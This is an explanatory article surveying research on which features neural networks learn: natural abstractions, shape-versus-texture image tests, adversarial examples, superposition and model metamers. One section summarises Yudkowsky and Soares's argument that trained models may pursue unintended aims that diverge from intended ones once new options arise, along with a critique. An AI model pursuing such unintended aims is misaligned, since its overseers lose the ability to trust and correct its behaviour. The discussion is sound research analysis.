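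It also leaves open whether training finds sparse rules. Aaronson and colleagues list finding suitable algorithms and understanding the role of the margin as open problems. Goodman's objection also applies here, because what counts as one feature depends on the choice of coordinates. A network's first layer mixes its inputs, and a rule that is sparse in one set of coordinates may use all of them in another. A further theorem covers rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space, whether or not those directions line up with the axes. This removes the dependence on the choice of axes, but not on every possible redescription of the inputs.

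Aaronson and colleagues ran one experiment, using American census data with 711 columns. They trained models on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with a penalty that limited how many columns the models used. Accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on held-back Californians was almost the same in both cases, at around 87.6%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the drop. They present this result as an association because they could not check the theorem's overlap condition.

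### Natural abstractions

In all this work, researchers chose features such as colour, digit or background because people have words for them. Researchers separately debate whether a capable model would learn such concepts on its own. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and discards the rest. The hypothesis is that some abstractions are natural, so a wide variety of minds and machines will converge on using them.

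The standard example is a gas. Nobody can track all its molecules, but its temperature contains most of the information that matters to anything at a distance. Wentworth formalises this idea as a natural latent, a variable that makes the parts of a system approximately independent once it is known and that can be recovered from any one part. For example, consider a thousand flips of a bent coin. If you know the coin's bias, seeing the first 500 flips doesn't help you predict the last 500. You can also estimate the bias quite well from either half. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent of the flips.

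Theorems about natural latents show that these variables can be translated between two observers who make the same predictions using different internal variables. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds the empirical claim that the world contains many natural latents and that human concepts mostly correspond to them.

Even if this is true, it does not rule out shortcuts. Grass is as natural an abstraction as a cow, so a cow classifier that responds to grass is using a human concept, though not the intended one. Natural abstraction would make alien features rarer, but the biases described above would still determine whether the classifier uses the cow or the grass.

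*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue, and neither will someone who has never come across a laptop have a concept of one. A tarantula would not grasp what Bulgaria is even if it were exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history.

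Harwood uses a small game to illustrate the last condition, that the systems must have similar goals. An agent moves around a 6-by-6 board of pixels and can flip each one between black and white. If it earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and its program has to be short, it will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An otherwise identical agent that earns points for a white rim and a black centre will form "rim" and "centre" instead. Harwood argues that once the hypothesis requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

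The main reply, in a comment below the essay, accepts only the condition about surroundings. The commenter argues that different senses should not prevent convergence, since infrared light and radio waves became useful concepts as human abilities grew, even though human eyes cannot see them. Different goals and constraints should not prevent it either, and if they did, that would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis. This applies only to systems that are under pressure to develop general abilities and actually develop them. A narrow agent may use only some of the natural abstractions, but it will draw them from the same discrete set. A very powerful system could do without them by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct should use them.

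This answers the pixel game, because neither agent needs any general ability to play it. Another commenter put both agents on one board, where each would have to predict the other and so would need all four concepts. However, if two systems fail to converge, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that they were not yet capable enough, so it needs a measure of general ability that does not depend on convergence.

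### Convergent, confused and alien concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between these two. It argues that learners form similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and that the result depends on those pressures. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because both need to swim fast, while squid, which live in the same water but have no backbone, look nothing like them. One pressure on learners is nearly universal, because computation takes resources and good concepts compress information. A full physical description of an apple involves about 10^25 numbers, while treating it as one object often requires only its position, its momentum and a few others.

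According to the essay, different learners should therefore share human concepts to different degrees. Aliens from our universe would probably have concepts of arithmetic and geometry. If they lived at our scale, they would also have concepts of containers, tools and obstacles. If they learned from human data, as today's AI models do, they would have concepts of chairs, money and promises.

On this view the agreement is real but may fail under strong optimisation, when something searches hard for inputs or actions that score well on the learned concept. The essay gives the example of an image classifier that recognises apples as people do until someone searches for a tiny pixel change that makes it label an apple a "toaster". It raises the same concern about moral concepts, since an AI's idea of goodness might match ours in every ordinary case but differ from ours once a powerful system optimises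 hard for it. A commenter who defends natural abstractions replied that learners need to share only the near-universal pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, but doubted that the human concept of "good" is natural in this sense.

A third conjecture is that how human-like a model's concepts are depends on how capable the model is. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* as an interpretation of the views of Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Stronger models have crisper and more familiar concepts, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

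The evidence given for the rising part was that InceptionV1, an image network, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. The final part was a guess about models that did not yet exist, but researchers can now look for it in fields where models do better than people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus on a model's aims more than its concepts. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training selects for behaviour, and that many different aims produce the same good behaviour during training. They expect that the model will probably end up with an aim that is related to the intended one but differs from it in accidental ways, and that the two aims will lead to different behaviour when the model gains new options. They compare this to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy sweeteners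 and use contraception.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth treats the question of abstractions as a major source of their disagreement and gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being basically right about it. But the argument about aims does not depend on alien concepts, because a model could understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else, just as the cow classifier could contain information about the ground without using it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises the argument that AIs with alien motivations would be unsafe for that reason. Strange motives might still lead to acceptable behaviour in the situations an AI actually meets, so the step from alien to unsafe needs a separate argument.

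### What the theories predict

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Among features that fit, a network uses the one with the simplest boundary, even if this costs accuracy | Networks regularly use a complex feature when a simpler one predicts as well |
| Gradient starvation | Weakening the fast feature during training makes the network learn the neglected one | The neglected feature stays unlearned although the fast one no longer explains the labels |
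| Availability | Making a feature larger or easier to extract increases reliance on it, even if its reliability stays the same | Reliance follows reliability alone |
| Sparsity | Rules that use fewer features lose less accuracy when irrelevant features change | Rules that use many features hold up equally well |
| Natural abstraction | Generally capable learners in the same surroundings share a discrete set of concepts, despite different senses and goals | Equally capable learners form concepts that do not translate |
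| Convergent abstraction | Agreement with people weakens under new architectures, new training pressures or strong optimisation | Agreement survives all of these |
| Olah's conjecture | Concepts become more familiar up to human-level performance and less familiar beyond it | Concepts stay familiar far beyond human performance |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Models pursue unintended aims once new options separate these from the intended ones | Models keep to the intended aim in situations very unlike training |

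Researchers can test the first four theories with small networks and synthetic data, and have partly done so. Natural and convergent abstraction are harder to tell apart because they make the same prediction for models with similar designs and similar human data. The considerable agreement researchers have measured between such models' internal representations is therefore consistent with both theories. A better test would compare capable systems that learned from different senses and under different pressures, or would optimise hard against a concept on which a model and people seem to agree. The argument about aims matters most when an AI has far more power than anyone could safely give it in an experiment.

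## Image tests that set shape against texture

Researchers have separated shape from texture by making pictures that combine one animal's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The design is the same as the cow and camel grid, with shape and texture in place of animal and background.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test of shape against texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a study of convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each shape and each texture before the two were combined.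 A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture in the style of another, then combined objects with textures to make 1,280 pictures.

Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. They then clicked one of 16 category buttons. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture, and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers converted their answers to the same 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example.

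The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Suppose a network sees 200 conflict pictures and names the shape's category for 30, the texture's category for 90 and something else for 80. Its shape bias is 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. The calculation ignores the other 80 answers, so a network that named the shape 3 times, the texture 9 times and an unrelated object 188 times would also score 25%. Shape bias therefore measures how often a network chooses shape over texture when it names one of the two, not how well it recognises shapes.

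People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the four networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, scored 22.1%. It gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% when shown a cat with elephant skin, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that networks rely on texture because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and because a network's first layers detect small local features. This explanation fits the idea of availability. He also proposed treating texture as shape at a fine scale, which turned out to matter for interpreting the test.

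Elephant skin is part of what an elephant looks like, so it isn't spurious in the way a hospital's text marker is. But the networks gave it more weight than people did, so they were likely to fail on things like sketches and toys, which have the right shape but the wrong surface.

### Local edges and whole outlines

"Shape" can mean the overall outline of an object or the small curves and corners along it. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the two separately. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19, a convolutional network, had recognised, and rearranged the parts to keep most of the local edges but not the overall outline. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the network gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and kept the overall outline, people had no difficulty, but the network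 could no longer classify the objects.

The scrambling experiment used only six pictures and ten students, but the network's other errors fit the same explanation. For a silhouette of a bear simplified to mostly straight lines, its top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

Baker and colleagues also filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object. VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label in 23 pictures and a lower one in 17. Its top answer, however, was the correct shape for only 5 pictures and the correct texture for only 4. A ratio of shape to texture choices would not show that the model recognised neither in most pictures.

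### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Later networks became much better at recognising unusual pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of out-of-distribution pictures and compared them with those of networks trained on between a million and a billion images. On most sets, the best networks were more accurate than the people, who saw each picture only briefly.

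To check whether people and networks also find the same pictures hard, researchers use a measure called error consistency. Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of the pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. Error consistency is the share of the remaining distance that they actually cover:

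error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 84% of the pictures, the result is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks of different designs made very similar mistakes to one another, but that their mistakes overlapped with people's little more than expected by chance. One network, which had feedback connections and was regarded as the best available model of the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50. By 2021, networks were nearly as accurate as people on distorted pictures, but Geirhos and colleagues still found that the two differed substantially in which pictures they got wrong, although in many cases the gap was smaller for networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times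 as much data.

### Newer tests of shape

The gap had not closed by 2026. In September of that year, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserves the object's internal details but destroys the large outline.

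No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever they had to recognise an object by its silhouette alone. Their stranger errors included labelling cats as crossword puzzles (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026).

Silhouettes also look unlike the photographs a network is trained on, so failing to recognise one is not purely a failure to use shape. In the earlier study, VGG-19's top five guesses included the right answer for 20 of 40 black silhouettes on white, but for only 7 when the colours were reversed and 9 when the figures were red. The outlines were identical in all three versions. The network recognised a cannon in black, but when the cannon was red, one of its top guesses was "fire engine".

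Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, point out that silhouettes lack the shading and shadows that reveal an object's three-dimensional form, and that style transfer distorts them. They therefore rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 angles, with 100 different textures on each model. They made two versions of each of the resulting 120,000 images, one with shading and one without.

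| | Without shading | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| Networks: answer matches the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks: answer matches the texture | 27% | 19% |
| People asked to name the shape | 87% | 92% |

The network figures are averages over five networks, whose shape bias rose from 56% to 70% when the pictures had shading. Part of the texture bias in earlier tests may therefore reflect missing information about shape. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the researchers told people which cue to name but gave the networks no such instruction. But even if every texture answer counted as a shape answer, the networks would reach only 61% without shading, compared with 87% for people.

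The benefit of shading depended on the viewing angle, but in opposite ways for people and networks. When an object faced the viewer or stood in profile, people identified 95% of the shapes with or without shading. When it faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained from shading at both kinds of angle, but more at the familiar front and side views (12 percentage points) than when the object faced away (8). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that makes a picture look more like their training pictures. The result supports this only indirectly, because it shows where shading helps and not what the networks compute from it.

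A third approach breaks up the outline itself. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented drawings of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. Recognising these drawings requires contour integration, or joining separate pieces of an edge into one outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Herzog and Schrimpf, 2025), an earlier account of the work, reports that people were highly accurate even when few pieces remained, while most of the networks barely did better than chance. People also did better when the fragments pointed along the outline than when they had no direction. The networks that shared this preference were better at the task.

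### Do conflict pictures exaggerate the texture bias?

ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 22% in the 2018 test, but 56% in 2026 on the pictures without shading. The network type and training data were the same, so much of this difference must come from the test pictures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the 2018 pictures that could explain a low score:

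- The textures contain shapes. The "texture" of a chair, for example, is a picture of many chairs, so a boat covered in it contains recognisable pieces of chair.
- Style transfer put the texture on the background as well as the object, so the texture took up much more of the picture than the shape did.
- The buttons that people clicked showed small icons of the categories, and the silhouettes on them may have nudged people towards answering by shape.

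The 2026 pictures avoid the second problem by showing the object on a plain black background, which may be one reason for the higher score.

Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and suppressed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs, and the people chose from written category names instead of icons. Each figure below is accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

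| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP (transformer trained on pictures with text) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

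With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% when local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 test made this look like reliance on texture.

The conflict test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and the suppression test shows whether it can still classify images without one of them. The two results can therefore differ without either being wrong. For example, a network might add up points for each category and choose the one with the most. A matching texture is worth 3 points, a matching shape is worth 2, and every other category gets 1 point from stray details. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always chooses "elephant" and has a shape bias of 0%. Smoothing away the texture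 in an ordinary photograph of a cat leaves "cat" with 2 points and every other category with 1, so the network still classifies it correctly.

The disagreement is also partly about words. If a patch of fur or a row of chair legs is shape at a fine scale, as Kriegeskorte suggested, then "texture" in one study overlaps with "local shape" in the other. Both descriptions fit the results with scrambled silhouettes, where the network followed local edges and ignored the overall arrangement.

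The suppression test has weaknesses, some of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. The filter leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges between the squares. Some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared those networks for the test. The test also can't show how well anyone recognises an object from its shape alone. People kept 97% of their accuracy when photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, although rearranging the parts of a silhouette had cut their accuracy to 28%. The pieces of a photograph still contain eyes, wheels and fur, which people also use when the outline is gone.

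How researchers select test pictures can matter as much as how they alter them. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a study that cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last small crop, the share of people who recognised the picture dropped by 0.71, while the corresponding drop for machine vision was 0.14. This difference, which seemed to show that people depend on precise details that machines don't use, came at least partly from using human failures to choose the pictures. When a network's failures determined the cropping instead, the network had a fairly large drop and people had a small one.

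### Models that answer questions about pictures

Most of the networks in these studies can only assign a picture to a category. Vision-language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also answer questions about pictures. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests of all three. The models were excellent at recognising objects but did badly at apparently simpler tasks, such as comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. Developers have released stronger models since, so these weaknesses may have shrunk.

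These models are also harder to test for spurious features than simple classifiers are. They learn from huge, varied data and aren't trained to predict a single set of labels, so nobody can list in advance the correlations that might mislead them.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects spurious correlations from existing sets of questions about pictures, including correlations that involve backgrounds, textures and objects that usually appear together. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 correlations. Each has one original question and 10 synthetic examples, which the researchers generated while checking that the correlation was real, for a total of 1,364 multiple-choice questions.

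Several examples of each correlation help distinguish a repeatable error from a single odd picture. Because the correlations vary, researchers can also train a model on some and test it on others, to see whether it learns to ignore irrelevant cues in general or only the ones it was trained on. But the benchmark consists entirely of examples that could mislead a model, so a model's score is a poor measure of how often spurious features mislead it in everyday use.

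### Architecture, training data or scale?

Training data is the best-supported cause of these differences, because researchers have changed it while keeping the architecture the same. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicates the category. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% when trained on these pictures, compared with 22% when trained on the originals. The original photographs had not required it to learn much about overall shape. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the stylised ones.

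This effect may be narrower than the jump to 81% suggests. Cutler and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs. Its shape bias on their pictures without shading was 58%, barely higher than the 56% of a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs. Mixing the two kinds of photograph may have weakened the effect, since texture was still informative in half of the training images. Alternatively, training on stylised pictures may mainly teach networks to cope with style transfer.

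The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of the pictures. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of data, the networks for everyday photographs relied most on local shape. Those for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture. Relying on texture is often sensible in aerial and satellite images, because a field or a residential area looks more like a texture than an object with an outline. A strong preference for shape could make a network worse at such tasks.

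Architecture matters in extreme cases, since a network restricted to tiny patches cannot use the overall outline. Its effect is harder to isolate among ordinary designs. Of the five networks that Cutler and colleagues tested, the least texture-biased was ViT, a transformer that can relate any part of a picture to any other. The most texture-biased was Swin, a transformer that relates parts only within a local window. The difference could come from design or from training data, since ViT had also seen about 300 times as many training images.

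ViT also appears to have learned useful shape features in ordinary training but given them too little weight. Retraining only its final layer, which weights the features computed by earlier layers, raised its accuracy at naming shapes in shaded pictures from 62% to 97.7%. The retrained layer may have partly learned those particular objects, since all the pictures came from the same 100 object models.

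Feedback connections, which the brain has and most image networks lack, do not seem necessary for joining up contours. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes experiments by Doshi and colleagues in which networks without them learned to do this from suitable pictures. The networks did best when trained on the contours that people find easiest to see, and could then handle a wide range of curves. Networks trained on other curvatures were less flexible.

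The evidence that training on more images helps is mostly correlational. In the study of fragmented drawings, networks began to approach human performance only when they had trained on about 5 billion images, and the human-like preference for directional fragments grew with the amount of training data. But networks trained on that much data usually differ from those trained on less in other ways, such as their design and what they were trained to predict. Herzog and Schrimpf also tested contour integration more directly by training networks to do it, which gave them a high shape bias. This makes it plausible that large datasets help partly by teaching contour integration, and that a smaller dataset with the right pictures could do the same.

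The number of weights alone explains little of the difference between models. ViT, DeiT and CLIP all have 86.6 million weights in the versions that Burgert and colleagues tested, but they kept 64%, 73% and 76% of their accuracy, respectively, when local shape was disrupted. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, was the closest to people on every kind of suppression except colour. Learning from language may have led it to make distinctions more like people's, but its training also differed from that of the other two in other ways.

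The kind of visual experience may matter more than any of these. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested models trained on multiple views of natural scenes rather than on labelled photographs. These were the first models to match human accuracy on an established test of three-dimensional shape perception, and they were not trained on the task. Measures taken from the models also predicted which errors people made and how long they took to answer. The test is different from naming a silhouette, so the result does not contradict the failures of the 200 networks in the New York study. It does show that a general learning method can produce human-like judgements of shape when the training data contain the right spatial information.

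## Altered images that expose features people do not see

Tests of shape, texture and shading compare features that people can name. Researchers look for unnamed features by having a computer search for images that a network and a person classify differently.

The best-known examples are adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with a change that people miss or dismiss as noise but that changes a network's answer. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture of a bear that a network classifies as a truck after such a change. Researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change, often to a few steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A change made for one network often works on others, even those with a different design or training data.

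Researchers first tended to explain adversarial images as flukes caused by training or by the huge number of possible images. A second explanation is that the change to the image alters a feature that actually predicts the class.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the second explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.5, but a small change can shift f by 2 in either direction. The worst-case average is then 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the feature is useful on ordinary images but on average indicates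 the wrong class on altered ones. They call this a non-robust feature. People don't notice the change that reverses it, so they presumably don't rely on it.

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real photographs:

1. They trained a network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
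3. They altered the photograph slightly so that the network assigned it to the new class, and gave it that label. To a person, it was now a dog with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training data for the new network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
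| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet has fewer and broader classes than the full ImageNet.

When the researchers picked classes at random, the visible content of a photograph was almost unrelated to its label, so the new network must have learned mainly from the slight changes. If these had been meaningless quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped the new one classify ordinary photographs. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the class. The labels did carry a little visible information, since a change towards "cat" can make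 a picture very slightly more cat-like, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

The fixed rule avoids the leak and works like a cue-conflict test. In training, the visible dog and the hidden cat features both predicted the label "cat". In the test, an ordinary photograph of a dog has visible features that were paired with "cat" and hidden features that were paired with "dog". A network that relied only on visible features would get almost every photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it had learned the hidden features even though the visible ones predicted the training labels just as well.

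Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training photographs to keep only the features used by a network that had been trained to resist adversarial changes. A new network trained normally on these photographs was also fairly resistant, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The hidden patterns also help explain why the same change can fool many networks. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled photographs were also most easily fooled by images altered to fool the original network.

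Not every adversarial image works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that are just bugs, in that they do not transfer to other networks and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

The photographs in the final test came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the experiment shows only that the hidden patterns predict the class within a collection. A hospital's text marker on an X-ray can do that too.

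The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses these results in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. The question is whether the hidden patterns belong to the things photographed or to the way people produced and collected the photographs. A fine regularity in cat fur would be a real pattern, and a network that used it might be picking up something about cats that people have missed. A trace of image compression that happened to be more common in pictures of cats would be an artefact and a spurious feature, even though no person could see it.

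*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are artefacts of a dataset from those that are entangled with robust features. Both kinds may occur together. The entangled features may look like noise in isolation but be part of something meaningful. The paper concludes that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than adversarial changes make them look.

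Testing the relabelled networks on photographs from different cameras and collections would help show whether they rely on artefacts or real patterns, because a real pattern should still predict the label there and an artefact should not.

### Interference between packed features

Another account does without hidden patterns in the data. Networks can store more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

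aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (overlap between vᵢ and vⱼ)

Suppose the direction for "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 200 unrelated features. An ordinary picture of a dog might activate two of them at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading for "cat". The network can learn to ignore that much. But a change that raises all 200 features by only 0.05 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which is as much as a real cat would add. Natural pictures almost never contain that combination, but it can be found by searching for it.

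Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units, in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks that packed their features more tightly were generally easier to fool, and training them on altered examples reduced the packing. In ResNet-18, a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A tool that breaks activations down into separate features worked better on networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which they take as a sign of less packing.

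Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between a model's features to predict which changes would fool it. In a small artificial task with as many dimensions as classes, the features did not overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped (superposition), and the search found almost exactly the predicted changes. The researchers then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. In one case, a change that made a classifier label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", in line with the overlaps. Across many altered images from ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. Adversarial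 changes still worked at ten dimensions, so something other than overlap in that layer must explain most of their structure. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary to cause the vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with wrong-looking labels. They argue that the slight changes contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, and that a new network can learn from those features. The way the network packs the features would be alien to people, but the features themselves need not be. This explanation requires the second network to pack its features much as the first did, which is plausible if the two were trained on similar data. In the artificial task, changes transferred between networks 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the features into one arrangement, and 5% of the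 time when the data allowed different arrangements. But the reinterpretation is a theoretical argument that their experiments did not test.

The two accounts are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature may be robust if it has a direction to itself and brittle if it overlaps with directions that affect the answer.

### Images that only the network recognises

An adversarial image looks the same to a person as the original but changes the network's prediction. A model metamer is the reverse, an image that a network treats as equivalent to a natural image but that may look nothing like it to a person. The name comes from colour research, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical.

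In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by adjusting random noise until the network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural photograph. The activations at every later layer then match too, including those at the output layer. If the network discards only details that people also consider irrelevant, its metamers should still be recognisable to people.

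People had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers made from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers of standard networks, many of which looked like noise. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the natural photographs, as intended. Several of these networks were among the best at predicting the brain's responses to pictures. The results were the same for networks trained on much larger collections of images and for those trained without labels. Metamers of speech-recognition networks sounded like noise.

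Texture bias does not explain why people struggle to recognise the metamers, since training models on stylised pictures left the metamers just as hard to recognise. Training on adversarial images with their correct labels made them easier to recognise, an effect that training on images with random changes of the same size did not produce. Even after adversarial training, people could not fully recognise metamers from the late layers.

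Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of many image networks, the metamers that people struggled to recognise were largely the ones that other networks also failed to recognise. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to each network rather than shared across networks.

This is compatible with the finding that adversarial changes transfer between networks, because the two tests examine different things. Adversarial changes exploit the patterns a network responds to, and networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same predictive patterns. Metamers exploit differences that a network ignores, and training on ordinary photographs places few limits on which differences those are. For example, training never penalises a network for treating a cat and a patch of noise alike if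 the noise never occurs in the data.

Each person may have similar blind spots that other people don't share. Nobody can check directly, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues point out that some changes to training and design made networks less idiosyncratic, so at least some of this idiosyncrasy is avoidable.

### What people can see in these images

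Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a network's answers. Their first experiments used 48 "fooling" images, strange patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When shown all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance. This suggested that people and networks respond to many of the same features.

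Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels, the average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, while guessing would give 2%. The 88% figure is high because a participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as above chance. Blindfolded participants would have produced a figure of about 45% by the same measure.

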